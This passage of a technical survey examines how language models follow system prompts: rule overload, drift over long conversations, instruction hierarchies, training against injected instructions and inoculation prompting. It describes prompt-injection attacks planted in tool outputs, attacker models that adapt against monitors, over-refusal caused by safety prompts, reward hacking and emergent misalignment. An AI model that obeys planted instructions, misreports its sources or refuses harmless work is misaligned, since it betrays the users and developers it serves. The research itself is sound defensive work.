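Part of this fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of its rules in 77% of conversations when there are 5 and in only 36% when there are 20. Newer models follow each rule more reliably, so it takes more rules to produce the same fall. The table shows the percentage of Eliav's essays that followed every rule, averaged over both placements and four ways of formatting the rules.

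| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Claude Sonnet 5's 75% at 20 rules corresponds to about 98.6% per rule. If that rate had held, about a third of its 80-rule essays would have been perfect, but none of the 160 were. The model therefore followed individual rules less reliably as others were added, even though the added rules were the easier kind, which only required or banned a word. None of the five models is its developer's largest. Following 80 rules in one essay is also harder than applying each rule when a user triggers it, so models may be able to follow a longer list of rules that apply separately.

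A developer may care more about how many rules a model follows than about whether it follows all of them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposes measuring a model by the number of rules it can apply at a given accuracy. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so that all rules are equally difficult and a program can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini, by then an old model, could apply 37 to 38 rules at 95% accuracy. The number fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

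Kutomanov also summarises AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark that combines the system prompts of real agent applications with user requests. These instructions are long and mix conditions, formatting rules and tool descriptions. The best model at the time followed fewer than 30% of them completely.

### Obedience over a long conversation

A system prompt should apply to the fiftieth reply as well as the first. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on that family of models, describes how its early chat models stopped following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. Meta's solution was a way of preparing training data called *Ghost Attention*:

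1. Take an existing dialogue and choose an instruction that should apply throughout.
2. Attach the instruction to every user message and have the latest chat model generate replies. The instruction is always close by, so the model tends to follow it.
3. Remove the instruction from every message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result, with the loss set to zero for all earlier turns, so that it learns only from the last reply.

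The model learned to reply as if someone had just repeated the instruction. Meta created the instructions by randomly combining hobbies, languages and public figures, then shortened half of them, for example to "Figure: Napoleon".

To evaluate the method, people asked the model about its assigned name or hobby. Without Ghost Attention, it answered correctly every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it always answered correctly up to turn 20. This shows that the model could still recall the information when asked, which is easier than acting on it unprompted. The questions also covered the same kinds of instruction as the training data, and Meta gives only examples for other kinds, such as always answering in haiku.

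Newer models do far better than that early Llama, but they still follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, using constraints that real people had given to chatbots. Between the first reply and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% with one constraint set at the start, by 38% with three set at the start, and by 63% with three introduced one after another. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the corresponding drops were at most 12%, 25% and 40%.

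The constraints in SEQUOR come from the user, so the test measures how instruction-following fades in general rather than how well models follow system prompts. Its judge, another language model, wrongly rejected about a tenth of the replies that followed a constraint. These errors lower all the scores but do not obviously explain why the scores fall over time.

*StateWise* (2026) found a similar decline in a shorter test. Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7% of the constraints in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. A system prompt that told the model to list its current constraints before each answer made performance worse, because only 0.3% of the lists matched the true constraints.

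Assigned personalities also fade as models drift back towards their default style. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models over 100 turns and found that sarcastic personas became milder and cold ones warmer. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona likewise came to resemble the same models without one. Their answers also became safer, so fading is not always harmful.

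One explanation is that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this hypothesis to Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that study had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself. Meta's measurements fit the hypothesis, since its model kept attending to the system message for longer after Ghost Attention.

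Lost attention may not be the main cause. Li and colleagues proposed a method that restores attention during generation, but Mu and colleagues saw little improvement from any version they tried. In their distractor tests, adding examples of an unrelated task made the test harder when the examples were spread over separate turns, but not when they were all in one user message. Earlier replies may therefore act as precedents. After a model has answered twenty messages in one style, its input contains twenty examples of that style and only one system prompt asking for a different one.

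The decline may also have a limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off, and that reminders lowered the level at which it settled. Kutomanov cites a 2024 test, MMMT-IF, in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 points. Mistral AI's library has a similar effect when it puts the system text in front of the last user message.

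Reminders also help in long coding sessions, where software often replaces old history with a summary to save space. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and found that these summaries did not reliably restore the original persona, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens moved all of the models back towards their usual assistant style. Some models began to drift almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed.

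### Moving the prompt into the parameters

Ghost Attention trains a model to keep following an instruction without repeated copies of it. Context distillation, which Meta used on Llama 2's safety prompt, trains a model to follow an instruction that has been removed altogether.

A newer version trains on the model's own attempts. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has a student model write a reply without the prompt, while a teacher model that does have the prompt provides the target probabilities. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the loss in full:

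L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here x is the user's request, c is the prompt, and y is the |y|-token reply generated by the student π. At each position t, the KL term compares the student's next-token probabilities, computed without c, with those of the teacher π_T, computed with c.

Suppose a customer of the shop asks about pruning roses. The student, without the rule, assigns probability 0.5 to a first word that declines and 0.5 to one that answers. The teacher, with the rule, assigns 0.9 to declining and 0.1 to answering. The KL term is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Because the student generates the replies, it gets corrections in the situations its own behaviour leads to.

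Distillation makes requests shorter and does not rely on anyone remembering to include the prompt. But the developer no longer has a text to read, edit or delete, and changing the rule requires more training. The model can also apply the behaviour to requests that don't call for it. Llama 2's developers found that distilling a safety prompt on ordinary requests caused more false refusals, so they used only requests meant to provoke harmful answers. Even then, some good replies turned into vague warnings. They therefore scored each distilled reply and the original with their safety reward model, and kept the distilled one only if it scored higher.

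A developer may also keep sending the prompt after distillation. If the student has fully absorbed it, adding it back should change nothing. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested this in 14 combinations of model and task, covering system prompts, text games and mathematics. In some, restoring the prompt made the student miss questions it had answered correctly without it. In others, the prompt still improved the answers, so the student had learned only part of what it contained.

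### Refusing more readily, or judging better

The false refusals in Llama 2 raise the question of whether a safety prompt increases refusals of harmful requests by making the model better at recognising them or by making it refuse more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. The method uses H, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F, the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

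Discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response criterion: c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful from harmless requests, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. The invented figures below show one model under three system prompts.

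| System prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Stricter | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Better | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The stricter prompt and the better prompt stop the same number of harmful requests, so they would score the same on a test containing only harmful requests. But with the stricter prompt, the model refuses almost twice as many harmless requests as it does with the original.

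Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They expressed each priority at three levels of detail, from a vague phrase to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases. They tested 13 models, ten of them on the same 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests.

The prompts mainly changed the criterion, c. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusal first, and it was lower with refusal first in all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, this drop in c raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also made models refuse more readily, lowering c from 0.506 to 0.363, but d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. Differences in d′ came overwhelmingly from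 the choice of model.

The prompt's priority had a small effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 for prompts that put answering first and 2.28 for those that put clarification first. The scoring may explain some of this difference, because the analysis counts a question or a safe alternative in response to a harmful request as a failure to refuse, even though it may be the best response. A prompt that encourages such replies can therefore lower d′ without making the model worse at recognising harm.

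Because of cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three large commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each. The main result held when they left these models out and when they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests. A language model classified the replies, and one human rater agreed with its labels on 69% of a sample of 105.

The same labels show that the prompts only partly controlled the models. Prompts that put clarification first raised the share of replies asking for more information from 32.3% to 47.4%, and those that put refusal first raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%.

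## Training models to rank conflicting instructions

The garden shop's developer wants the assistant to answer only questions about orders, but a customer may ask for advice on roses, and a web page that the assistant reads may contain a command from a stranger. An *instruction hierarchy* ranks these sources to determine whose instruction the assistant should follow when two conflict.

### The ranking since 2024

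*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that OpenAI's models rank conflicting instructions by source, with system messages first, then user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs. The paper compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because text from a stranger's web page could override the developer's instructions.

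A model should still follow most lower-ranked instructions. Wallace and colleagues call an instruction *aligned* if it fits the higher-ranked ones and *misaligned* if it does not. If the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned, but a request to explain a physics equation is misaligned, even though it is harmless. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can and otherwise refuse.

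Each case needed its own training data:

- For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread the parts over different messages. The model learned to answer as if the whole request were in the system message.
- For misaligned instructions, the model learned to give the answer it would have given without seeing them, or to refuse if it had no way to proceed. Every instruction on a web page counted as misaligned.

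SFT and RLHF on this data made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust on the main tests and up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack absent from training. A system message explaining the ranking helped far less. The trained model also refused more often on two tests made up of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

OpenAI later added the developer role, and its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. The *Model Spec* uses a slightly different list because it also ranks its own rules. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the *Model Spec*'s authority levels as root, system, developer, user and guideline. No message can override a root rule, while a guideline is a default that developers and users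 can change. Tool outputs have no authority by default.

Anthropic ranks parties instead of message roles, with itself first, then operators (the companies and developers who build on Claude), then users. Its published constitution for Claude describes this as a rough order of trust, with exceptions. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against their basic interests, and an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions earns less trust. The garden shop's rule about orders would outrank a customer's request under either company's scheme. An instruction to deceive customers about a dangerous product would fail under OpenAI's scheme because it conflicts with a higher-level rule, and under Anthropic's partly because the shop would lose trust by giving it.

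### A formal rule and an example

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express OpenAI's ranking as a rule about sets of answers. Start with B₀, the set of all possible answers. Then take the roles in order, from system down to tool, and let Cᵢ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of role i:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one answer is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

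Each role can therefore narrow the choice but can never reopen it, and a role whose demands would leave no answer has no effect.

Suppose the provider's system message forbids giving out home addresses, and the shop's developer message requires replies in English. A customer asks for a reply in Spanish that includes the tracking number. For simplicity, suppose there are only four possible answers.

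| Answer | Language | Tracking number | Home address |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | Yes | No |
| B | English | No | No |
| C | Spanish | Yes | No |
| D | English | Yes | Yes |

1. The system message rules out D, which leaves A, B and C.
2. The developer message rules out C, which leaves A and B.
3. The user message allows only C. Neither A nor B satisfies it, so the rule ignores the message and keeps both.

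Answer B is now acceptable, although it leaves out a tracking number that nobody objected to. The rule discards the customer's whole message because one part of it conflicts with the developer's. If the rule treated the two requests separately, it would drop the request for Spanish and keep the request for the tracking number, so only answer A would be acceptable.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. The model is meant to reject the conflicting parts of a user's prompt and still help with the rest, as most customers would expect.

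Splitting messages into instructions needs care, however. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) defines an instruction as active unless it conflicts with one from a higher level. Suppose the system message allows English or Spanish, the developer asks for French and the user asks for Spanish. The system message overrides the developer's request. Read literally, the definition also makes the user's request inactive, because it conflicts with the developer's request, even though that request is itself inactive. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, the request for French has no effect and the reply is in Spanish.

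### Training on generated conflicts

OpenAI describes three ways reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions can go wrong. A model may rank the instructions correctly but fail because the task is too hard. A language model that judges the replies may make mistakes. And the trained model may learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious, which earns a high reward without understanding the ranking.

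Guo and colleagues' dataset, IH-Challenge, addresses each problem. Its tasks are simple, such as including a certain word, writing valid JSON or not revealing a PIN. A short Python program grades each reply only on whether it follows the higher-ranked instruction, so the grade stays valid whatever the lower-ranked message contains. Some tasks discourage needless refusals by including harmless requests that look forbidden. For instance, the higher-ranked message may give a password and state that it is not confidential, and a model that refuses to repeat it fails.

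The researchers prepared the higher-ranked messages and graders in advance but generated the conflicting messages during training:

1. An attacker model without safety training reads the task and writes a message meant to make the trained model break the rule.
2. The attacker tries this message on the current version of the model and sees the grade.
3. It revises the message, within a fixed number of tries, and submits a final version.
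4. The model being trained writes several replies to that version, and the program's grades serve as the rewards.

The attacker's parameters never change, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on an improving opponent. Guo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's other abilities.

In the shop example, a grader that checks only for English would accept both A and B. The conflict tasks therefore train the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction, but do not directly reward it for doing the compatible part of a request.

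Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in this way. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some benchmarks use the same kinds of task as the training, but scores also rose by 7 points on both RealGuardrails tests, which Mu and colleagues wrote independently. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The table gives other results from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

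| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's test of commands hidden in tool outputs | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests similar to those in training | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests from TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
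| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between system and developer instructions. A provider needs the model to rank these correctly to hold developers to the provider's rules, so the improvement mostly benefits whoever outranks the user. The chat results also qualify the claim of minimal capability loss, because the model's replies to ordinary requests became less competitive, although it answered science and mathematics questions as well as before.

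The tasks that penalise refusal were essential. Without them, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, so a developer who measured only resistance to attacks would have preferred the model trained without them. But that model's average score on harmless requests was worse, falling from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

### Reasoning about the conflict first

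Zheng and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning and program-checked rewards in November 2025, but they treated ranking as a reasoning problem. They added a hint to the system prompt for the model to think about how the system and user prompts relate, and to give the system prompt precedence.

Their dataset, VerIH, has 7,192 examples, each with a checkable constraint in the system prompt. In half of them, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's message to conflict with the constraint. Guo and colleagues criticise the dataset for using fixed conflicts and harder underlying tasks, and expect training on it to cause more needless refusals.

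The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the conflicts in IHEval, a benchmark of instruction ranking.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning with hint | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.22 | 32.08 | 34.34 | 57.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.12 | 34.81 | 46.48 | 63.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.07 | 40.65 | 47.83 | 66.04 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.90 | 71.08 | 90.96 | 92.50 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.51 | 20.15 | 19.98 | 38.28 |

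For Qwen3-8B, reasoning and the hint together added 21 points of accuracy, and training added another 17. Training on random rewards brought no gain on this benchmark, so the content of the reward mattered. For Qwen3.6, a larger model from 2026, reasoning and the hint added 48 points, and training added less than two more. This model could apparently already work out the ranking but often did not unless the prompt told it to.

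Although the training data contained nothing about safety, most of the models also became better at resisting harmful requests that the system prompt prohibited. Phi-4-mini-reasoning was an exception and became easier to defeat on one of the TensorTrust tests.

### Preference training with five levels

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) use DPO instead. They define five levels, numbered 0 to 4: the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. This gives ten pairs of levels that can conflict. In each training pair, the preferred reply follows the higher level and the rejected reply follows the lower one.

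Ordinary DPO treats all of these violations as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger add an offset, δ, that depends on the levels involved:

L = −log σ(β · Δr − δ(i, j))

δ(i, j) = α · (j − i) · (4 − i)

Here i is the level that should prevail and j is the level that conflicts with it. Δr measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one, β scales that movement, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. With a larger offset, the model has to favour the preferred reply by a wider margin before the loss becomes small.

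With the paper's setting of α = 0.3, the offset is 0.3 · 4 · 4 = 4.8 for a tool output that overrides the platform's policy, but only 0.3 · 1 · 1 = 0.3 for one that overrides the user. Training therefore puts much more pressure on the first case.

They also changed the format of the model they trained, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. New special tokens mark the start and end of each level, and every token's embedding includes a learned signal for its level. The table gives results in per cent. The plain-text column covers the same conflicts without the new markers.

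| Version | Conflicts resolved correctly | Same conflicts in plain text | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5 | 66.0 | 4.4 |
| SFT only | 33.2 | 49.3 | 9.2 |
| SFT and ordinary DPO | 81.4 | 79.0 | 12.0 |
| SFT and DPO with offsets | 83.8 | 79.3 | 5.7 |

The rise from 24.5% to 83.8% overstates how much the model learned about which instructions take priority. The untrained model had never seen the new markers and gave no reply to about half of the marked conflicts. In plain text, it already resolved 66.0% of conflicts, and training raised that by only 13 points. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model adapting to an unfamiliar format, as with the mathematics templates that Liu and colleagues tested.

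The offsets themselves mainly reduced needless refusals, from 12.0% to 5.7%, and slightly improved how the model handled conflicting instructions. The level signal in the embeddings seems to have a similar effect. When Bolliger and Jäger removed it from a version with a simpler offset, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They trained each version only once, on one small model, and they warn against using the method as the only safeguard.

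### Conflicts that models still get wrong

In early tests, models often failed to prioritize the system message over the user's. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of incompatible constraints, such as a system message requiring a response of at least ten sentences and a user message requiring fewer than five. Given only one constraint, the models followed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When two conflicted, they followed the system message's constraint in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average, with a small Qwen2.5 model lowest and GPT-4o mini highest.

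The models' existing biases often determined which constraint they followed. When both constraints were in the user message and neither had priority, all six models favoured lowercase over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. They differed on word count, with the Qwen model strongly favouring fewer than 50 words and the smaller Llama model at least 300. The models rarely mentioned the conflict, but when the GPT-4o models did, they almost never followed the user's constraint, unlike the other models. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training on the hierarchy.

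The same models did much better when the prompt labelled the constraints and stated which took priority. With both the labels and this guidance in the user message, the four larger models followed the right constraint in 75% to 81% of cases. So they could rank two instructions, but they had not learned to treat the system role as the sign of higher priority.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* compares conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts inside a single message. Some of the eight models tested followed an instruction less often when it came from the system. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system in only 10% of conflicts. Adjusting a network's internal values may not easily fix this, because in *Who is In Charge?* such adjustments strengthened whichever instruction the model already favoured.

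Newer models are far better at ranking conflicting instructions, but the improvement is very uneven. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. Some conflicts are between system and user instructions, and the rest are between user instructions and instructions planted in a tool's output. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which selected models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

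| Model | System against user | User against tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

A developer cannot infer a model's score in the second column from its score in the first. For example, Grok 4.20 obeyed the system prompt almost as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6, but was much easier to mislead through tool outputs. The scores do not measure usefulness, because a refusal can count as a success if the rule only prohibits something. The strongest models in the table date from early 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones.

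The models complied in 53.2% of cases when the system message prohibited all tool use, compared with 89.5% when it prohibited just one tool. Wording that told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule and prohibited some workarounds raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. Warnings about tool outputs raised Grok 4.20's score in the second group from 31.0% to 88.9%, but left Qwen3 235B at about 5%.

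### Many levels and long conversations

Five levels may be too few for software in which several agents, instruction files and people contribute to one prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore attach a number to each instruction and tell the model to prioritize instructions with lower numbers. For example, if an instruction to indent code with two spaces has level 7 and an instruction to use tabs has level 3, the model should use tabs. Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of them, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%.

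A model passes only if it satisfies every instruction that should prevail, which is hard even without conflicts. About half of the tasks have an average of almost 13 such instructions. Ranking adds to the difficulty. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of prevailing instructions fixed but went from six levels with no conflicts to twelve with up to 11 conflicts, and accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points.

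On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4's score rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 8 points on these tasks when the numbering changed so that instructions with higher numbers took priority. Small changes to the numbers that preserved their order reversed GPT-5.4's result on 16.4% of tasks, although some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

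Kariyappa and Suh examined the written reasoning of three models to find out why they followed the wrong instruction, which a final score does not show. They distinguished three failures: the model may overlook or misstate a relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly but still write a reply that breaks the higher-ranked one. In one example of the third failure, the model wrote in its reasoning that a secret code must not appear in the answer, then included the code anyway.

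The researchers also placed harmless exchanges between the system message and the conflicting request, and failures generally became more common as the conversation grew. When Qwen3.6 failed on formatting rules, the main cause shifted from ranking the instructions wrongly to overlooking the system's instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often failed on safety rules because its reply did not follow its reasoning.

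Models can often detect a violation that they fail to prevent. In one test, the system message required English and the user asked for French. Gemma 4 31B kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one intervening exchange and in none after eight. But when researchers asked it whether the request conflicted with its instructions, its answers were near-perfect at every conversation length.

Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build a monitor. The model drafts a reply, checks the draft against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrites it if necessary. Across three models, this removed 81% to 99% of failures on formatting rules but increased the typical response time by 48%.

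### Learned priority as a security boundary

There is good reason to doubt that a trained ranking can serve as a security boundary, which has to withstand people who try repeatedly and learn from each failure. Databases resist injected commands because software keeps a customer's text separate from the commands it executes. Bolliger and Jäger point out that a language model, by contrast, handles every token with the same built-in privilege. The ranking is a learned tendency, so a message unlike any in training may defeat it.

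The measurements support this doubt. After training on IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini scored 1.00 on OpenAI's fixed set of tool attacks. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks from the dataset and refine their attempts as they went. The participants succeeded on 11.7% of tasks. When the researchers trained an attacker model against GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate also climbed steadily. The best monitor Kariyappa and Suh tested removed 86% of GPT-5.3's failures on fixed tests, but only 45% when the attacker could adapt.

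The gains are nevertheless large. Before the training, the human attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks, with an average of 33 attempts per task. Afterwards they made 52 attempts per task and succeeded about a third as often. When the same model also checked each reply, their success rate fell further, to 7.1%.

Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single failure can do. The garden shop can accept a few successful attacks if the worst outcome is that its assistant explains how to prune roses, but not if the assistant can issue refunds or look up addresses. In that case, the lookup program should check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer, whatever the model outputs. Wallace and colleagues likewise saw their training as a complement to outside safeguards, such as asking a user to approve an action.

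Such safeguards work best for actions, because a program can block a tool call much more easily than it can tell whether a summary is honest. Honest reporting therefore depends more on training. The models tested in IH-BENCHMARK resisted planted instructions to close other customers' support tickets in 94.0% of cases, but resisted instructions to misreport what a source contained in only 45.4%.

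## When behaviour trained under one system prompt appears under others

A model trained on the instruction hierarchy should follow it under every system prompt, but developers sometimes want a behaviour to appear under only one prompt. For example, a company may offer several personalities for its assistant and reward each style only when the system prompt asks for it.

Such a reward does not by itself confine the style to its prompt. Suppose the garden shop adds an optional "cheerful gardener" prompt, and training pays a bonus b for each reply with a plant pun written under it. If a share a of the training conversations has this prompt, the bonus adds the following to the average reward:

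a · b · (share of replies with puns when the prompt is present)

The formula does not include how often the model puns without the prompt, so a model that puns only under the cheerful prompt receives the same reward as one that puns for every customer. Unless something else in training penalises puns in other conversations, the rewards do not determine which of the two models results. As with reinforcement learning under a single chat template, the outcome then depends on how the network generalises. Because the same parameters are used for every prompt, training under one prompt can easily change behaviour under others.

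### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this in a released product. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%, but this did not look alarming at the time.

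With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI found mentions of creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality's system prompt told the model to be a playful and wise mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. The passages OpenAI quotes from the prompt do not mention creatures.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3% of mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other responses did.

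This ratio could have causes other than training. The prompt invites whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore examined the training, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

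That explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but they also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the prompt. The two rates can still be very unequal. If mentions triple from 780 to 2,340 per million replies with the prompt, and from 10 to 30 without it, the rate with the prompt remains 78 times the rate without it.

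OpenAI also describes a loop that could spread the habit further:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies contain a creature.
2. The model produces creatures more often in later training samples.
3. Some of these samples become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning makes the model still more likely to produce creatures.

The third step matters because SFT teaches a model the incidental wording of a reply as well as the intended behaviour. If an example reaches the SFT data without the prompt that produced it, the model learns directly to show the habit in ordinary conversations. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

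OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the Codex developer prompt. It also published a command for users who wanted the creatures back, which deletes every line mentioning goblins from Codex's built-in instructions. The instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so it suppresses the habit only where it is present.

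Comparing outputs for the same task shows fairly directly that the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. It is less certain that this reward caused the goblins in other conversations. Transfer from the Nerdy prompt would explain the parallel growth that OpenAI saw, but so would a common cause, such as creature words in SFT data shared by all the personalities. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run. Retiring a prompt does not remove a habit from later models, as GPT-5.5 shows, but it is unclear from that model whether the reward or the reused data preserved the habit.

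### Requesting a trait in order to contain it

OpenAI wanted to confine a style to one prompt but apparently failed. Two papers from October 2025 describe attempts to confine unwanted behaviour to a prompt by adding an instruction to produce it during training and removing the instruction afterwards. The two groups learned they were testing the same idea and agreed to call it *inoculation prompting*.

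In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first used a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

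Tan and colleagues also tested *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility towards humans. Their three datasets contained insecure code, replies that exploit a scoring rule, and expressions of odd but harmless tastes in art and music. In all three cases, training under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment in tests without the prompt. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which this prompt does not describe.

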